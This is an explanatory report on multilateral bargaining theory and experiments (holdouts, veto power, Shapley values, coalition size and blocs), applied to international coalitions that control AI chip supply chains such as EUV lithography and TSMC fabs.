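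The order of deals that is best for the convener need not be best for the group as a whole. A 2017 version of Muenster and Reisinger's paper, *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities*, shows that total gains are highest when the convener deals first with the party that has more bargaining power. If the weaker party has no bargaining power and comes second, the convener will keep the whole surplus from the second deal, so it takes that deal fully into account when it settles the terms of the first. This matters when the parties are choosing how much to trade or how strict to make a control, and not just dividing a fixed sum.

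A convener that has to invest before the talks begin faces another problem. If it will keep only a quarter of the coalition's value, it gets 25 cents of every dollar its investment adds. Miceli and Segerson show that it will stop investing when another dollar would add less than four dollars of value. Economists call this the holdup problem, and it would arise even with a single supplier. It would reduce American spending on a joint data centre. Spending on a substitute for TSMC is different because it both adds value and reduces Taiwan's share.

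### Offers the other suppliers can see

A model with a coin toss and a single offer is easy to solve, but governments can make counteroffers. *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2009) models a buyer that negotiates with all its sellers at once. In odd rounds the buyer makes offers, and in even rounds the sellers name their prices. A seller who reaches a deal is paid immediately and leaves. After each round the buyer can give up and take a small outside payoff. A discount factor δ measures patience. If δ is 0.95, a gain that arrives one round later is worth 5 per cent less.

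When only one supplier has yet to sign, the bargaining is a two-party game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982. The side whose turn it is to propose gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus and the other side gets δ/(1 + δ), or 51.3 and 48.7 percent when δ is 0.95. When two suppliers are still outside and the convener wants both to sign today, each knows that if it refuses while the other accepts, it will be the only one missing and can propose the split in the next round. Neither will sign for less than 48.7 percent, which leaves the convener with 2.6 percent. The convener will give up if it has an alternative worth more than that.

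If offers are secret, the convener cannot sign one supplier cheaply today and the other tomorrow. Taiwan might accept a low price if it believed that the Netherlands would stay out and that the convener would abandon the project if Taiwan refused too. But the convener would gain by secretly signing the Netherlands on the same day, because that would complete the coalition a round earlier. Taiwan can work this out, so it expects to be the last member needed and refuses the low price. When the bargainers are patient enough and the project is worthless with anyone missing, the convener gives up in the first round.

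When offers are public, Taiwan can see that the Netherlands has not received an acceptable offer. If Taiwan refuses, nobody will have signed, and the convener's threat to leave becomes credible. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta find an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by changing alone) in which one supplier signs for nothing, the other gets about half the surplus, and the buyer keeps nearly half. This requires the buyer to have some payoff from leaving, however small. A buyer with no alternative ends up with almost nothing when the parties are patient.

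This is evidence only that openness can help. With public offers, the same game also has equilibria in which the buyer gets anything between its outside payoff and one half, and some in which it walks away. Diplomats also tend to negotiate in private, so AI coalitions are closer to the bad case, in which offers are private.

A convener can gain more from being able to manage with an incomplete coalition than from making its offers public. If it could get more than half of the full value without the last supplier, there is an equilibrium in which every supplier signs in the first round and the convener keeps the whole surplus, even with secret offers. Bargaining with the last supplier would normally bring the convener about half of the full value. If it already has more than that, it can credibly threaten to stop, and a supplier that waited would get nothing.

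*Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2008), an earlier paper by the same economists, covers a buyer with no outside payoff. The buyer does badly if the project is worth less than half its full value without the last seller and nothing without the last two. But if the project still has some value without the last two sellers, the buyer can secure roughly that value with secret offers, and up to about half the full value with public offers.

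By this measure, a substitute for Taiwan that could deliver 40 per cent of the chip project's value would fall just short of the one-half threshold, while one that could deliver 60 per cent would change the talks completely. But the sellers in these models are identical, so the threshold is only a rough guide for suppliers as different as ASML and TSMC.

Conditional offers, which bind only if every supplier accepts, also solve the problem of secret talks. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta show that with such offers the full project can go ahead in the first round. But the buyer's share of the gains can be anything from nothing to everything, depending on what the parties expect of one another.

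Delay is another danger. Cai (2000) found that when one player bargains with the others one at a time, using binding cash offers, patient parties may take a long time to agree even though they all know everything about one another's interests. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta note that the delay could have come from the rule against simultaneous talks. In their own model, talks break down even without that rule when every seller is essential, so the difficulty is not just a product of Cai's set-up.

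### When any member can propose

In the models so far, the convener is a party to every deal. Uchiyama used a procedure in which a randomly drawn member proposes a coalition and a division of the surplus. David Baron and John Ferejohn published this procedure in 1989 as a model of legislatures, where any member may propose a plan. After a refusal, everybody waits for another draw, and the surplus is worth only δ times as much.

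A member will accept any offer at least as good as what it expects from waiting. The proposer therefore chooses the partners that expect the least from waiting, offers them exactly that much, and keeps the rest.

In the chip project with a perfect foreign substitute for Taiwan, each of the four players is equally likely to propose. When δ is 0.9, the United States and the Netherlands can each expect 42.3 and each chipmaker 7.7. If the United States proposes, it offers the Netherlands 0.9 × 42.3, or 38.1, and one of the chipmakers 0.9 × 7.7, or 6.9, and keeps 55. If Taiwan proposes, it has to offer the United States and the Netherlands 38.1 each, so it keeps only 23.8.

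| Discount factor δ | United States and Netherlands, each | Taiwan and its substitute, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| Approaching 1 | 50 | 0 |

Patience matters so much because the two kinds of member face different risks. The Netherlands will be part of any deal, so a failed round only delays its gains, but Taiwan could be left out if the next proposer chooses the other chipmaker. When delay itself does almost no harm, the Netherlands can hold out for nearly everything it wants, and Taiwan has to accept whatever keeps it in the deal.

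Winter (1996) reached the corresponding result in *Voting and vetoing* for committees in which some members have a veto, such as the United Nations Security Council. As Nunnari (2021) explains in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, the share going to members without a veto falls towards zero as members lose less from delay.

Winter also examined two ways of limiting the power of veto members, which were setting a deadline and adding members without a veto. The four-player example shows why a deadline works. In the final round, anyone who refuses gets nothing, so whoever is drawn to propose takes everything, and each of the four can expect 25 before the draw. With one earlier round and negligible loss from delay, the United States and the Netherlands can expect 31.25 each and the chipmakers 18.75 each. With two earlier rounds, the chipmakers can expect only 14.1 each. A replaceable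 supplier should therefore welcome a binding deadline, and an indispensable one should try to extend it.

These results do not depend on the random draw. In *Multilateral Bargaining for Resource Division*, the members propose in a fixed order that everybody knows beforehand. Every veto player gets something, and how much depends on its place in the order. A member without a veto gets nothing unless it moves first. Voting weight matters only if it gives a member a veto.

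Export controls differ from these one-off divisions because governments revise them repeatedly and the last agreement stays in force until they adopt another. Nunnari models three members who repeatedly divide a fixed sum, with the previous division as the fallback. One member has a veto, and any change needs that member's vote and one other. In Nunnari's equilibrium, the veto player ends up with almost everything, whatever the starting point. The shift is slow if the members are patient, because a partner that votes for a change knows it will have less bargaining power in later rounds and demands extra compensation.

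Letting the veto player propose less often only slows its gains, but if it can never propose, it cannot improve on its initial share. An AI coalition could therefore limit an indispensable supplier's long-run gains by letting only other members draft changes, if the supplier accepted that rule. Nunnari's model has a single veto player. A chip coalition with several would find it harder to change its terms, since each could block any change that made it worse off.

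### Ukraine, Costa Rica and 80 economies

The agreements that Uchiyama studied can conflict even when every pair of countries has one. For example, three countries may accept one another's product certificates under three separate treaties, but a firm may still need a different test at each border because nobody reconciled the treaties. Groups of three countries can fix this with joint checks.

Uchiyama's theorem for Baron and Ferejohn's procedure gives each indispensable country's expected share as

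(1 − δη) ÷ (δk + n(1 − δ))

where n is the number of countries, k the number of indispensable ones, and η what the cheapest set of replaceable partners that the deal still needs can expect in total. As δ approaches 1, η falls to zero and the formula reduces to the equal split, 1/k. The table for the chip project follows from the same formula, with n at 4 and k at 2.

Uchiyama scores a repair by how clearly the checks would reveal the best-hidden inconsistency among the treaties. The score is zero if any inconsistency escapes every check. It would reach 0.97 with all 80 economies taking part and every possible check in place. It could still reach 0.97 without Germany or without France, but it could not exceed 0.071 without Ukraine or 0.079 without Costa Rica. Ukraine and Costa Rica can therefore each veto any repair with a target score above about 0.08, a power Germany and France don't have.

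Size is also a poor guide to how much a group can raise the score. If the 28 economies of the European Union, counting Britain, added every missing check among themselves, the score would not change. A group of 27 economies, mostly from outside the Union, could raise it to 0.33. For a target of 0.29, the theorem gives each of the ten indispensable economies a tenth of the surplus.

These countries could still ask for far more than the repair is worth. The losses that each economy's absence would cause the others add up to 17.0 across all 80 economies, while the whole gain is only 0.97. If each economy negotiated separately and claimed half the loss its absence would cause, the claims would total almost nine times the gain.

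How an agreement comes into force determines how much its members will contribute. Uchiyama designed a package of 50 checks involving 47 economies. If the package took effect only once all 47 had ratified it, they would pay up to 92 per cent of its value. If each check started as soon as its own three members had ratified, they would pay at most 14 per cent, because a country could refuse and still benefit from most of the other checks. Requiring all 47 ratifications stops free-riding but not holdout, since the indispensable countries can still claim the whole surplus if they can reopen the terms.

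Kazakhstan is nearly as indispensable as Japan but would receive only 0.3 per cent of the package's value. Uchiyama expects holdout to be most likely where a country's power exceeds its stake by this much. A chip supplier's government would be in a similar position if it cared little about the purpose of an AI coalition.

The trade figures show which economies could block a repair, but not what any of them has gained by threatening to do so. Uchiyama treats membership of a common treaty as a check, although nobody observed such checks in operation. The theorem also assumes that the countries can divide the surplus freely and are equally patient, and that refusal brings delay but no punishment. Every country has the same chance of making the next proposal, and the analysis covers only equilibria in which the first proposal succeeds.

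The assumption that members have equal chances to propose matters most for a coalition with a convener. If the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan are all indispensable, each one's share in Baron and Ferejohn's game equals its probability of proposing, however patient they are. With equal chances, each gets a third. If the United States makes 80 per cent of the proposals, it gets 80 per cent of the surplus and the two suppliers get 10 per cent each. If it makes all the proposals and the suppliers can only accept or reject them, it gets the whole surplus. Real suppliers can make counteroffers, so they should do better than that, but an equal split depends on the convener having no more control over the agenda than the other members.

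A government that ratifies a treaty has also provided most of what its partners need, whereas one that joins a chip coalition still depends on its companies for the supply. In Uchiyama's model, the same countries remain indispensable however long the talks last, which is why patience is such an advantage to them. But a convener waiting for Taiwan can build fabs in the meantime, and if those fabs open before Taiwan signs, Taiwan may no longer be indispensable.

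## How the number of members changes each one's leverage

If all the members of a coalition need one another and split the surplus equally, each gets a third in a coalition of three and a tenth in a coalition of ten. This is the simplest reason to expect a chokepoint state to do better in a small coalition, but it assumes that every extra member is indispensable and that the surplus is no larger with ten members than with three.

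### A smaller share of a larger surplus

A convener usually recruits another member to achieve more. Suppose the United States and the Netherlands would gain 60 between them by controlling exports of EUV machines, or 30 each. Extending the controls to DUV machines would raise the total gain to 100 but require Japan to join. If the EUV agreement would hold even without Japan, only the additional 40 depends on all three states. The Shapley value divides that 40 equally, so the United States and the Netherlands get 43.3 each and Japan gets 13.3. The Netherlands is better off because its gain rises from 30 to 43.3, even though its share of the total falls from 50 to 43 per cent.

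If the three states instead sign a single treaty that collapses without Japan, each gets 33.3. That is still more than 30, but if EUV controls alone had been worth 80, the Netherlands would have given up 40 to get 33.3. When an all-or-nothing coalition adds a member, the existing members lose unless the surplus grows enough to make up for the extra share. A third member must increase the surplus by at least half, a fourth by at least a third, and a tenth by at least a ninth. A chokepoint state therefore has little risk of losing from a larger coalition as long as the smaller agreement stays in force if the newcomer refuses.

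### Newcomers the coalition could do without

Suppose seven governments with no chip industry join the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. If the seven can neither help the project nor block it, their Shapley value is zero and the other three still get a third each. If the coalition decides by consensus, any of the ten members can block the project, so each gets a tenth, even though the seven still contribute nothing.

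Members without a veto may still get something if they can make proposals. In Baron and Ferejohn's procedure, with a discount factor of 0.9 and ten equally likely proposers, three of them indispensable, each indispensable state can expect 27 per cent of the total and each of the other seven 2.7 per cent. In Uchiyama's network of 80 economies, ten receive 51 per cent of the total Shapley value and the other 70 share the rest.

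A spare supplier is different again, because it cuts the share of the member it can replace, as in Taiwan's case, and raises everyone else's. Sarkar and Gupta (2022), in *Bargaining for Assembly*, work out what this does for a buyer who needs several sellers and pays each one when it signs. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit on the buyer's share depends on how many sellers are indispensable:

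| Indispensable sellers | Most the buyer can get |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One | 51.3% |
| Two or more | 2.6% |

A second chipmaker equal to TSMC would leave ASML as the only indispensable seller and raise the convener's limit from 2.6 per cent to about 50 per cent. Adding a third or fourth indispensable seller to the current two would not lower the limit below 2.6 per cent.

The buyer can get 100 per cent of the surplus only if the two cheapest combinations of sellers cost the same. If the project is worth 100, and the sellers' costs are 20 in the cheapest combination and 50 in the next cheapest, the buyer can get at most 50. An expensive American fab would limit what Taiwan could charge, but Taiwan would keep much of the benefit of being cheaper.

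A newcomer can also help some of the original members at the expense of others, even when it brings nothing new to divide. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso described this "paradox of new members" in 1976. In one of their examples, one member has three votes, two others have two each, and a proposal needs five votes to pass, so the largest member has a veto. A fourth member then joins with one vote, and the threshold stays at five. The three smaller members can now pass a proposal without the largest, which loses its veto. The Shapley–Shubik index of each two-vote member rises from 1/6 to 1/4, while the largest member's falls from 2/3 to 5/12.

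Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, found a much larger effect when they modelled the bargaining itself, and they observed a shift in the same direction in a laboratory experiment. Their players divide 120 points, with a randomly chosen proposer in each of up to 20 rounds. In theory, the newcomer raises each two-vote member's expected payoff from 1 point to about 30 and reduces the largest member's from 118 to about 45. If the original threshold was four votes, so that any two members could pass a proposal, the largest member's expected payoff instead rises from 40 points to about 45. An existing member should therefore look at which winning groups a newcomer would make possible, because the newcomer's size is a poor guide to its effect.

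### Many suppliers and many chances to refuse

A convener that bargains with its suppliers one at a time loses its share of the surplus much faster than it would under an equal split. Each settlement halves the convener's share, leaving it with a quarter of the surplus after two suppliers and 1/2^k after k suppliers.

If payments are final, the last supplier gets half the surplus whether it signs second or ninth, and extra members reduce only the shares of the convener and the earlier suppliers. If the agreement is contingent, the first supplier gets that half instead. A convener that must spend 5 per cent of the surplus to organise the coalition would start talks with four suppliers, which would leave it 6.3 per cent, but not with five, which would leave it 3.1 per cent.

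Talks can fail with far fewer suppliers than that, as in the earlier example where each supplier lost sales by joining. In *Breakdown in multilateral negotiations*, Göller and Hewer (2015) studied a buyer who needs two sellers and makes binding cash offers. They dropped earlier models' assumption that everyone would get zero without a deal, and found that complete breakdown can be the only equilibrium.

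Needing more members also makes a refusal more likely. If each needed member has a 90 per cent chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is 73 per cent with three members and 35 per cent with ten.

| Indispensable members, including the convener | Equal share | Convener's share after separate deals | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 81% |
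| 3 | 33.3% | 25% | 73% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.3% | 59% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 35% |

If the surplus is split equally, each member of the three-state coalition can expect 24 per cent of it after accounting for the risk of failure, compared with only 3.5 per cent in the ten-state coalition. The larger coalition would have to create about seven times as much value to be equally attractive to a member. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because real governments can reconsider after a first refusal. Their decisions also tend to be correlated. If all ten were worried about Chinese retaliation, for example, a credible promise of protection could win over most of them at once.

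Governments may also turn down deals that would benefit them all, because each has private information about its own costs. Suppose joining costs each supplier either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. A coalition of all the suppliers is worth 25 per supplier to the convener. With ten suppliers, the coalition is worth more than its total cost about 95 per cent of the time. But a supplier whose cost is 10 has an incentive to say it is 30, and the convener cannot afford to pay everyone 30. If it offers everyone 10, the probability that all ten accept is 1 in 1,024.

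The convener can do better by making the decision depend on how many suppliers report high costs, and by paying suppliers enough that they report honestly. If the convener must break even on average, the best such scheme produces agreement at most 71 per cent of the time with three suppliers and 49 per cent with ten. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved more generally that when everyone must agree and each party's value is private and independent of the others', the probability of an efficient agreement falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that agreement would be efficient.

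The theorem concerns very large groups, so it doesn't help a convener much in predicting whether three governments will agree. Chip suppliers have fewer commercial secrets than the model assumes, since ASML publishes its sales to China. Governments know less about one another's domestic politics, so it is hard to contradict a minister who says parliament will never accept a deal.

### Bargaining as a bloc

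Suppliers can weaken themselves by negotiating as a bloc. If the Netherlands and Taiwan negotiate separately with the United States, they get a third each. If they form a bloc, there are only two parties, so the bloc gets half and each supplier gets a quarter. John Harsanyi identified this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977.

These figures come from the Owen value, which applies the Shapley value in two stages, first between blocs and then within each one (*Dimensions of Power*, 2026). When a project fails if any needed member is missing, a member's share is 1/(p × m), where p is the number of separate parties and m is the number of needed members in its bloc (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, *Bargaining and membership*).

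One explanation, from Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues, is that a bloc replaces several "rights to talk" with a single one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, tested this by making a bloc's chance of proposing proportional to its size. The Netherlands and Taiwan would then keep their two thirds. A later version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012), shows that this change removes the paradox in all convex games, those in which a member adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a range of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power α. The paradox is strongest when α is zero and size has no effect. Suppliers that negotiate as a bloc should therefore insist on keeping separate seats and proposal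 rights.

A related problem arises when two members merely sign an agreement with each other first. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models a series of binding agreements and separates the size of the surplus from each player's relative share. An agreement that includes everyone always maximizes the surplus, but the shares depend on who signed what beforehand. With three identical players, the one that stayed out of the first agreement gets the largest share.

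Substitutes, by contrast, gain by joining forces. If Taiwan and a perfect foreign rival compete, they get a twelfth each, or a sixth in total. If they form a bloc, they become a single indispensable supplier and get a third, at the expense of the United States and the Netherlands. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) shows that joining forces helps partners when the presence of other players makes them less complementary, and hurts them when it makes them more complementary. It hurts the Netherlands and Taiwan because Dutch machines and Taiwanese fabs can complete the project together only if American designs are available, so the presence of the United States makes them more complementary. It helps the two chipmakers because each makes the other redundant once the United States and the Netherlands are both present.

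Segal also separates the right to use a partner's resources from the right to withhold them from the project. In the chip example, the whole gain comes from the right to withhold. If Taiwan could use its rival's fabs but could not stop the rival from supplying the coalition, the pair would still get only a sixth. South Korea may already have some of this advantage in memory chips, because its government can impose export controls on both Samsung and SK hynix.

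Substitutes don't necessarily need a formal bloc to keep their leverage. Sarkar and Gupta describe an equilibrium in which two sellers both demand slightly more than half the surplus and the buyer picks one at random. If either lowers its price, the other offers to sell at cost in the next round, so undercutting gains nothing. The equilibrium holds when the discount factor is above about 0.71. It would be hard to sustain between Taiwan and an American rival, because Washington has an interest in breaking it.

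A chokepoint state can also form a bloc with states that are not indispensable. If the Netherlands negotiated jointly with European partners that host no essential supplier, there would still be three parties and the bloc would still get a third. But the partners could make the Netherlands harder to punish, because an American penalty that cut the Dutch gain from 33.3 to 13.3 might not be credible against a bloc that had a larger market and could retaliate. The Netherlands would benefit as long as its partners asked for less than the 20 they had saved it.

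### The last seller outside an export-control alliance

An export-control alliance becomes much more powerful as it approaches complete control of a product. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures a coalition's power over a country by the loss the country would suffer if the coalition withheld its supplies. That loss is the most the coalition could make the country give up in return for continued access.

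If the coalition controls a share ω of a country's imports of some product, cutting them off multiplies the cost of obtaining that product abroad by

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers from different countries. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace.

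| Share the coalition controls | Cost multiplied by, σ = 6 | Cost multiplied by, σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 366 |

A country can reduce its losses by using domestic products, so its total loss rises less steeply than the cost of imports. Late joiners still have more leverage. When substitution is difficult, a supplier with 9 per cent of the market raises the cost of imports by only 13 per cent if it is the coalition's first member. If the coalition already has 90 per cent, the same supplier multiplies that cost by 19. Clayton and colleagues make a similar point about finance, expecting American power to increase considerably if Singapore joined the United States and its allies.

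The Netherlands and Japan are in this position with DUV machines. Whichever agrees to controls second can ask for something in return for closing off China's remaining source. In a supply-chain pact, the same 9 per cent of the market would add roughly 9 per cent to the members' supplies.

Clayton and colleagues do not model how coalition members share this power. They treat the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as members of an American coalition who would all carry out its threats, so their estimates do not account for a member refusing. The estimates also use 2019 data for broad sectors, and the elasticity for lithography machines could be lower than either value in the table.

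The last supplier may not keep its advantage for long, because even a small alternative can destroy much of the coalition's power. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the same economists argue that a disproportionate part of the loss comes when an alternative supplier grows from 1 per cent of the market to 10. SUERF's *Geoeconomic pressure* adds that a fall in control from 95 per cent to 85 can reduce power as much as a fall from 85 to 50. Clayton and colleagues also used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by increasing research and development. If those firms captured even a tenth of the Chinese market for a controlled machine, the last foreign supplier's consent would be worth much less to the alliance.

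## Laboratory experiments on vetoes and holdouts

*Voting and vetoing* predicts that a lone veto player gets nearly everything when players lose little by waiting. The usual theory of land sales predicts that whoever signs last has the advantage. Economists have tested both predictions on students, who bargain in small groups and keep the money they agree on. Veto players do well in these experiments, though much less well than predicted, and those who sign last have not reliably earned more.

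### What a veto was worth

Drouvelis and colleagues tested the paradox of new members at the University of Nottingham, and one of their three games directly measures the value of a veto. Groups of three students divided 120 points, worth £3.60. A proposal needed the votes of the strong player, who had the veto, and one of the two weak players. Delay took time but did not reduce the points available. Each of the 48 students played ten games, with changing roles and partners.

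The strong players averaged 70 points over the ten games and 79 over the last four, well short of the predicted 118. The weak players averaged 25 and 21 over the same periods. The students needed practice to use the veto. By the last four games, no strong player would accept 40 points, an equal share, while weak players accepted that offer 42 per cent of the time. Strong players' earnings had stopped rising by then, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain why they earned less than predicted.

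Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, also used groups of three with one veto player, and ran a control game without one. Each failed vote shrank the money by 5 per cent in some groups and by 50 per cent in others. At 5 per cent, in theory, the veto player should get 92 per cent of the money when proposing and 80 per cent when responding to someone else's proposal. Drouvelis and colleagues, who compared their own results with a 2007 version of the study, put the actual shares at 62 and 52 per cent, even counting only deals that left one member out.

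Groups with a veto player also took longer to agree, especially when delay cost little. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, attributes most of the extra delay to members without a veto, whose first proposals often failed. These members were also more willing to compromise than the veto players. *Dissertation abstract* (Sung, 2007), which summarizes the dissertation behind the experiment, reports that players in the control game fell between the two.

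A 50 per cent cost of delay should weaken a veto considerably, because a refusal destroys half of what the veto player is holding out for. Solving the same model with this cost gives the veto player an average share of 43 per cent, down from 84, and lowers the least they should accept from another proposer from 80 per cent to 21. But urgency seems to have weakened the veto less than the model predicts. Sung found that veto players in the groups facing this cost demanded more than the theoretical minimum, and the survey reports that the other members accepted lower shares when delay cost more.

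The right to propose raised a veto player's share by about ten percentage points, from 52 to 62 percent. Kagel and colleagues ran an extra treatment to separate the effect of proposing from that of the veto and found that the veto mattered more. Sung still recommends limiting veto members' right to make proposals, for example by keeping them out of the chair, because having both powers gave them too much power. In an AI coalition the United States would normally draft the offer, so a chokepoint supplier would resemble the veto player who responds. That player got more than half, but could choose between two interchangeable partners, whereas the Netherlands has no substitute for the United States.

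The strength of a veto may matter less to its holder than to everyone else. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) measured the guaranteed sum of money that responders valued as much as each of three degrees of veto power. Proposers feared the stronger vetoes, but responders cared only about whether they had one. If governments think the same way, a convener could satisfy a supplier with a limited veto.

### A rival that rarely replaced anyone

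In another of the Nottingham games, a fourth player joined and the strong player lost its veto, because the other three could now outvote it. In a third game there was no newcomer, but any two of the three original players could pass a proposal. These are the average points per player in the last four games:

| Game | | Strong player | Each weak player | New player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player has a veto | Predicted | 118 | 1 | – |
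| | Observed | 79 | 21 | – |
| Fourth player added | Predicted | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| | Observed | 51 | 31 | 8 |
| Any two of three can pass | Predicted | 40 | 40 | – |
| | Observed | 41 | 40 | – |

The newcomer raised each weak player's earnings, as the paradox of new members predicts, but the gain was about ten points, compared with 29 in theory. It was smaller mainly because weak players were already earning so much when the strong player had a veto.

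The coalition that excluded the strong player formed in only 12 per cent of the four-player games. But because it was possible, weak players could ask for more, and the strong player's take in deals with one weak player fell from 77 points to 66. Likewise, Intel could reduce what Taiwan can ask without winning many of TSMC's orders, as long as the convener could credibly turn to Intel. The effect in the laboratory was modest, though, at 11 points out of 120.

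In the third game, the strong player still had three votes to the others' two, but the extra vote made no significant difference to its earnings. After the fourth player joined and the threshold rose to five votes, the strong player earned 51 points instead of 41, mainly because the others included it in deals more often. Its share of each deal hardly changed.

### When everyone can refuse

If an AI project needs the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, each has a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, ran the closest experiment to this case. Groups of three Oxford students divided £20, which shrank by 10 per cent after each failed proposal. Half of the 48 students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. Each student played 15 games and was paid for one, chosen at random.

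Under unanimity, theory predicts that the proposer will get 38 to 40 per cent and the other two players 30 or 31 per cent each. Nearly every proposer asked for between 31 and 40 per cent, but only 11 per cent asked for as much as theory allowed. Under majority rule, the proposer is predicted to take about 70 per cent, give the rest to one partner and leave the third player with nothing. Proposers learned to leave one player out, but they gave the remaining partner 42 per cent on average.

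First proposals passed 87 per cent of the time under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of that difference arises because unanimity requires one more yes vote. But individual students were also more likely to refuse under unanimity. When an offer was exactly the amount they should accept in theory, 64 per cent refused it under unanimity, compared with 48 per cent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that this is because a student who refuses under majority rule risks being left out of the next proposal, whereas nobody can be left out under unanimity.

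Refusing gained the students very little. In the 22 cases where a student's refusal under unanimity counted, the rejected offer averaged 28 per cent and the next offer to the same student averaged 32 per cent. But only £18 was then left to divide, so the average offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76, while the group lost £2. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a 10 per cent cost of delay can use up most of what a holdout gains.

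Miller and Vanberg (2014) also compared group sizes. According to the survey, groups of three and groups of seven had delays equally often under unanimity. If responders decide independently, a pass rate of 70 per cent with two responders implies that each accepts about 84 per cent of the time. With six such responders, only 34 per cent of proposals would pass. Members of the larger groups must therefore have made more acceptable proposals or refused less readily. Multiplying members' separate chances of acceptance thus probably overstates the risk of failure in a large coalition.

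The students in these experiments could not talk to each other. When Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let players send messages, groups that needed unanimity agreed much faster and divided the money more equally. Most of their messages were public, and many were about fairness. Under majority rule, the messages were mostly private, and players competed to be included in the deal by offering to accept smaller shares, which left the proposer with more.

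Long talks can also prevent agreement. In an experiment by Anna Merkel and Christoph Vanberg, every second of conversation raised the probability that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Groups that needed unanimity talked longer and broke down more often, especially when members would receive different payoffs if they failed to agree. Chip suppliers' payoffs from failing to agree also differ a great deal, because they have different sales to lose in China and depend on American protection to different degrees.

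Some of the delay that vetoes cause is useful. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) studied groups whose surplus might grow if they waited. In theory, a majority may settle too early, while a group that needs unanimity waits whenever waiting is better for the group as a whole. The experiment supported these predictions. A supplier that refuses to sign a hasty agreement may therefore help the other members, though a convener would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary holdout during the talks.

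### Selling first and selling last

In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) ran six treatments of a game modelled on land deals, varying the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Responders held out under every procedure and earned more on average by doing so. Both sides opened more aggressively when they knew there would be several rounds, and less aggressively when delay was costly.

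In this experiment's games with several rounds, holding out mostly delayed deals, and nearly all of them eventually went through. More deals failed in the games with a single take-it-or-leave-it round. The games with several rounds also created more total value, even when delay was costly. A convener that sets a final deadline to discourage holdouts could therefore lose deals that would otherwise have gone through.

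Swope and colleagues ran an experiment with one buyer, two sellers and no penalty for delay. When the buyer paid each seller irrevocably at signing, the order of signing did not have the effect that theory predicts. Where the sellers' earnings differed, the first to sign earned more, and most sellers preferred to go first. These unconditional contracts led to more delay and more failed deals than contingent ones, which supports the theoretical case for contingent agreements.

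*Fairness and Transparency in One-to-Many Bargaining with Complementarity* found little sign of a last-seller advantage either. A buyer needed two items that were worth $100 together and nothing apart. After each round there was a 10 per cent chance that the game would end, and a buyer left with only one item lost what they had paid for it. One seller earned $1 a round until they sold, and the other earned $5.

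In theory, the buyer pays the $1 seller about $16 in the first round and the $5 seller about $74 in the second. In the games where the buyer got both items, the average prices were $24 to $30 for the $1 seller and $41 to $43 for the $5 seller. A seller's price did not depend on whether it sold first or second.

Because sellers were reluctant, reaching even one deal took more than five rounds on average, and the buyer got both items in only 40 to 44 per cent of games, compared with a predicted 90 per cent. When buyers got both items, they kept about $30, three times the predicted amount. Across all games, including the failures, they did no better than predicted, and in some conditions worse. The $1 seller earned more than predicted and the $5 seller less, so waiting did not raise sellers' earnings in general.

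In the transparency study, sellers cared about fairness to the same degree whether or not they could see the terms of the buyer's other deal, and however many sellers were left. They behaved as if each were in a two-person bargain and considered about 46 per cent of the deal's value fair. This might explain why first sellers did well in the experiment by Swope and colleagues. If the first seller takes 46 per cent of $100 and the second takes 46 per cent of the remaining $54, they get $46 and $25. But this explanation is only a guess, because sellers in the transparency study held this view of fairness and their prices still didn't depend on the order.

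In *Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012), one buyer and four sellers had 12 minutes to trade and could message one another. Contingent contracts made no significant difference to the buyer's earnings. Buyers earned less when information was public than when it was private and sellers could not check a buyer's claims about its budget.

The sellers' messages suggest that the contingent contracts did not help partly because sellers colluded more under them. Collins and Isaac speculate that these contracts made it easier to share the proceeds equally. Most of the messages about group strategy concerned who would sell last. These sellers evidently saw an advantage in selling last, unlike those who preferred to go first in the two-seller experiment. For a convener, the drawback of a contingent agreement may be that it gives suppliers a reason to coordinate their demands.

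### How far fairness pulls the shares

Nearly all of these results lie between an equal split and the share that theory predicts for people who care only about money. The table shows shares as percentages of the total.

| Party | Equal split | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto player, free delay, last four games | 33 | 98 | 66 |
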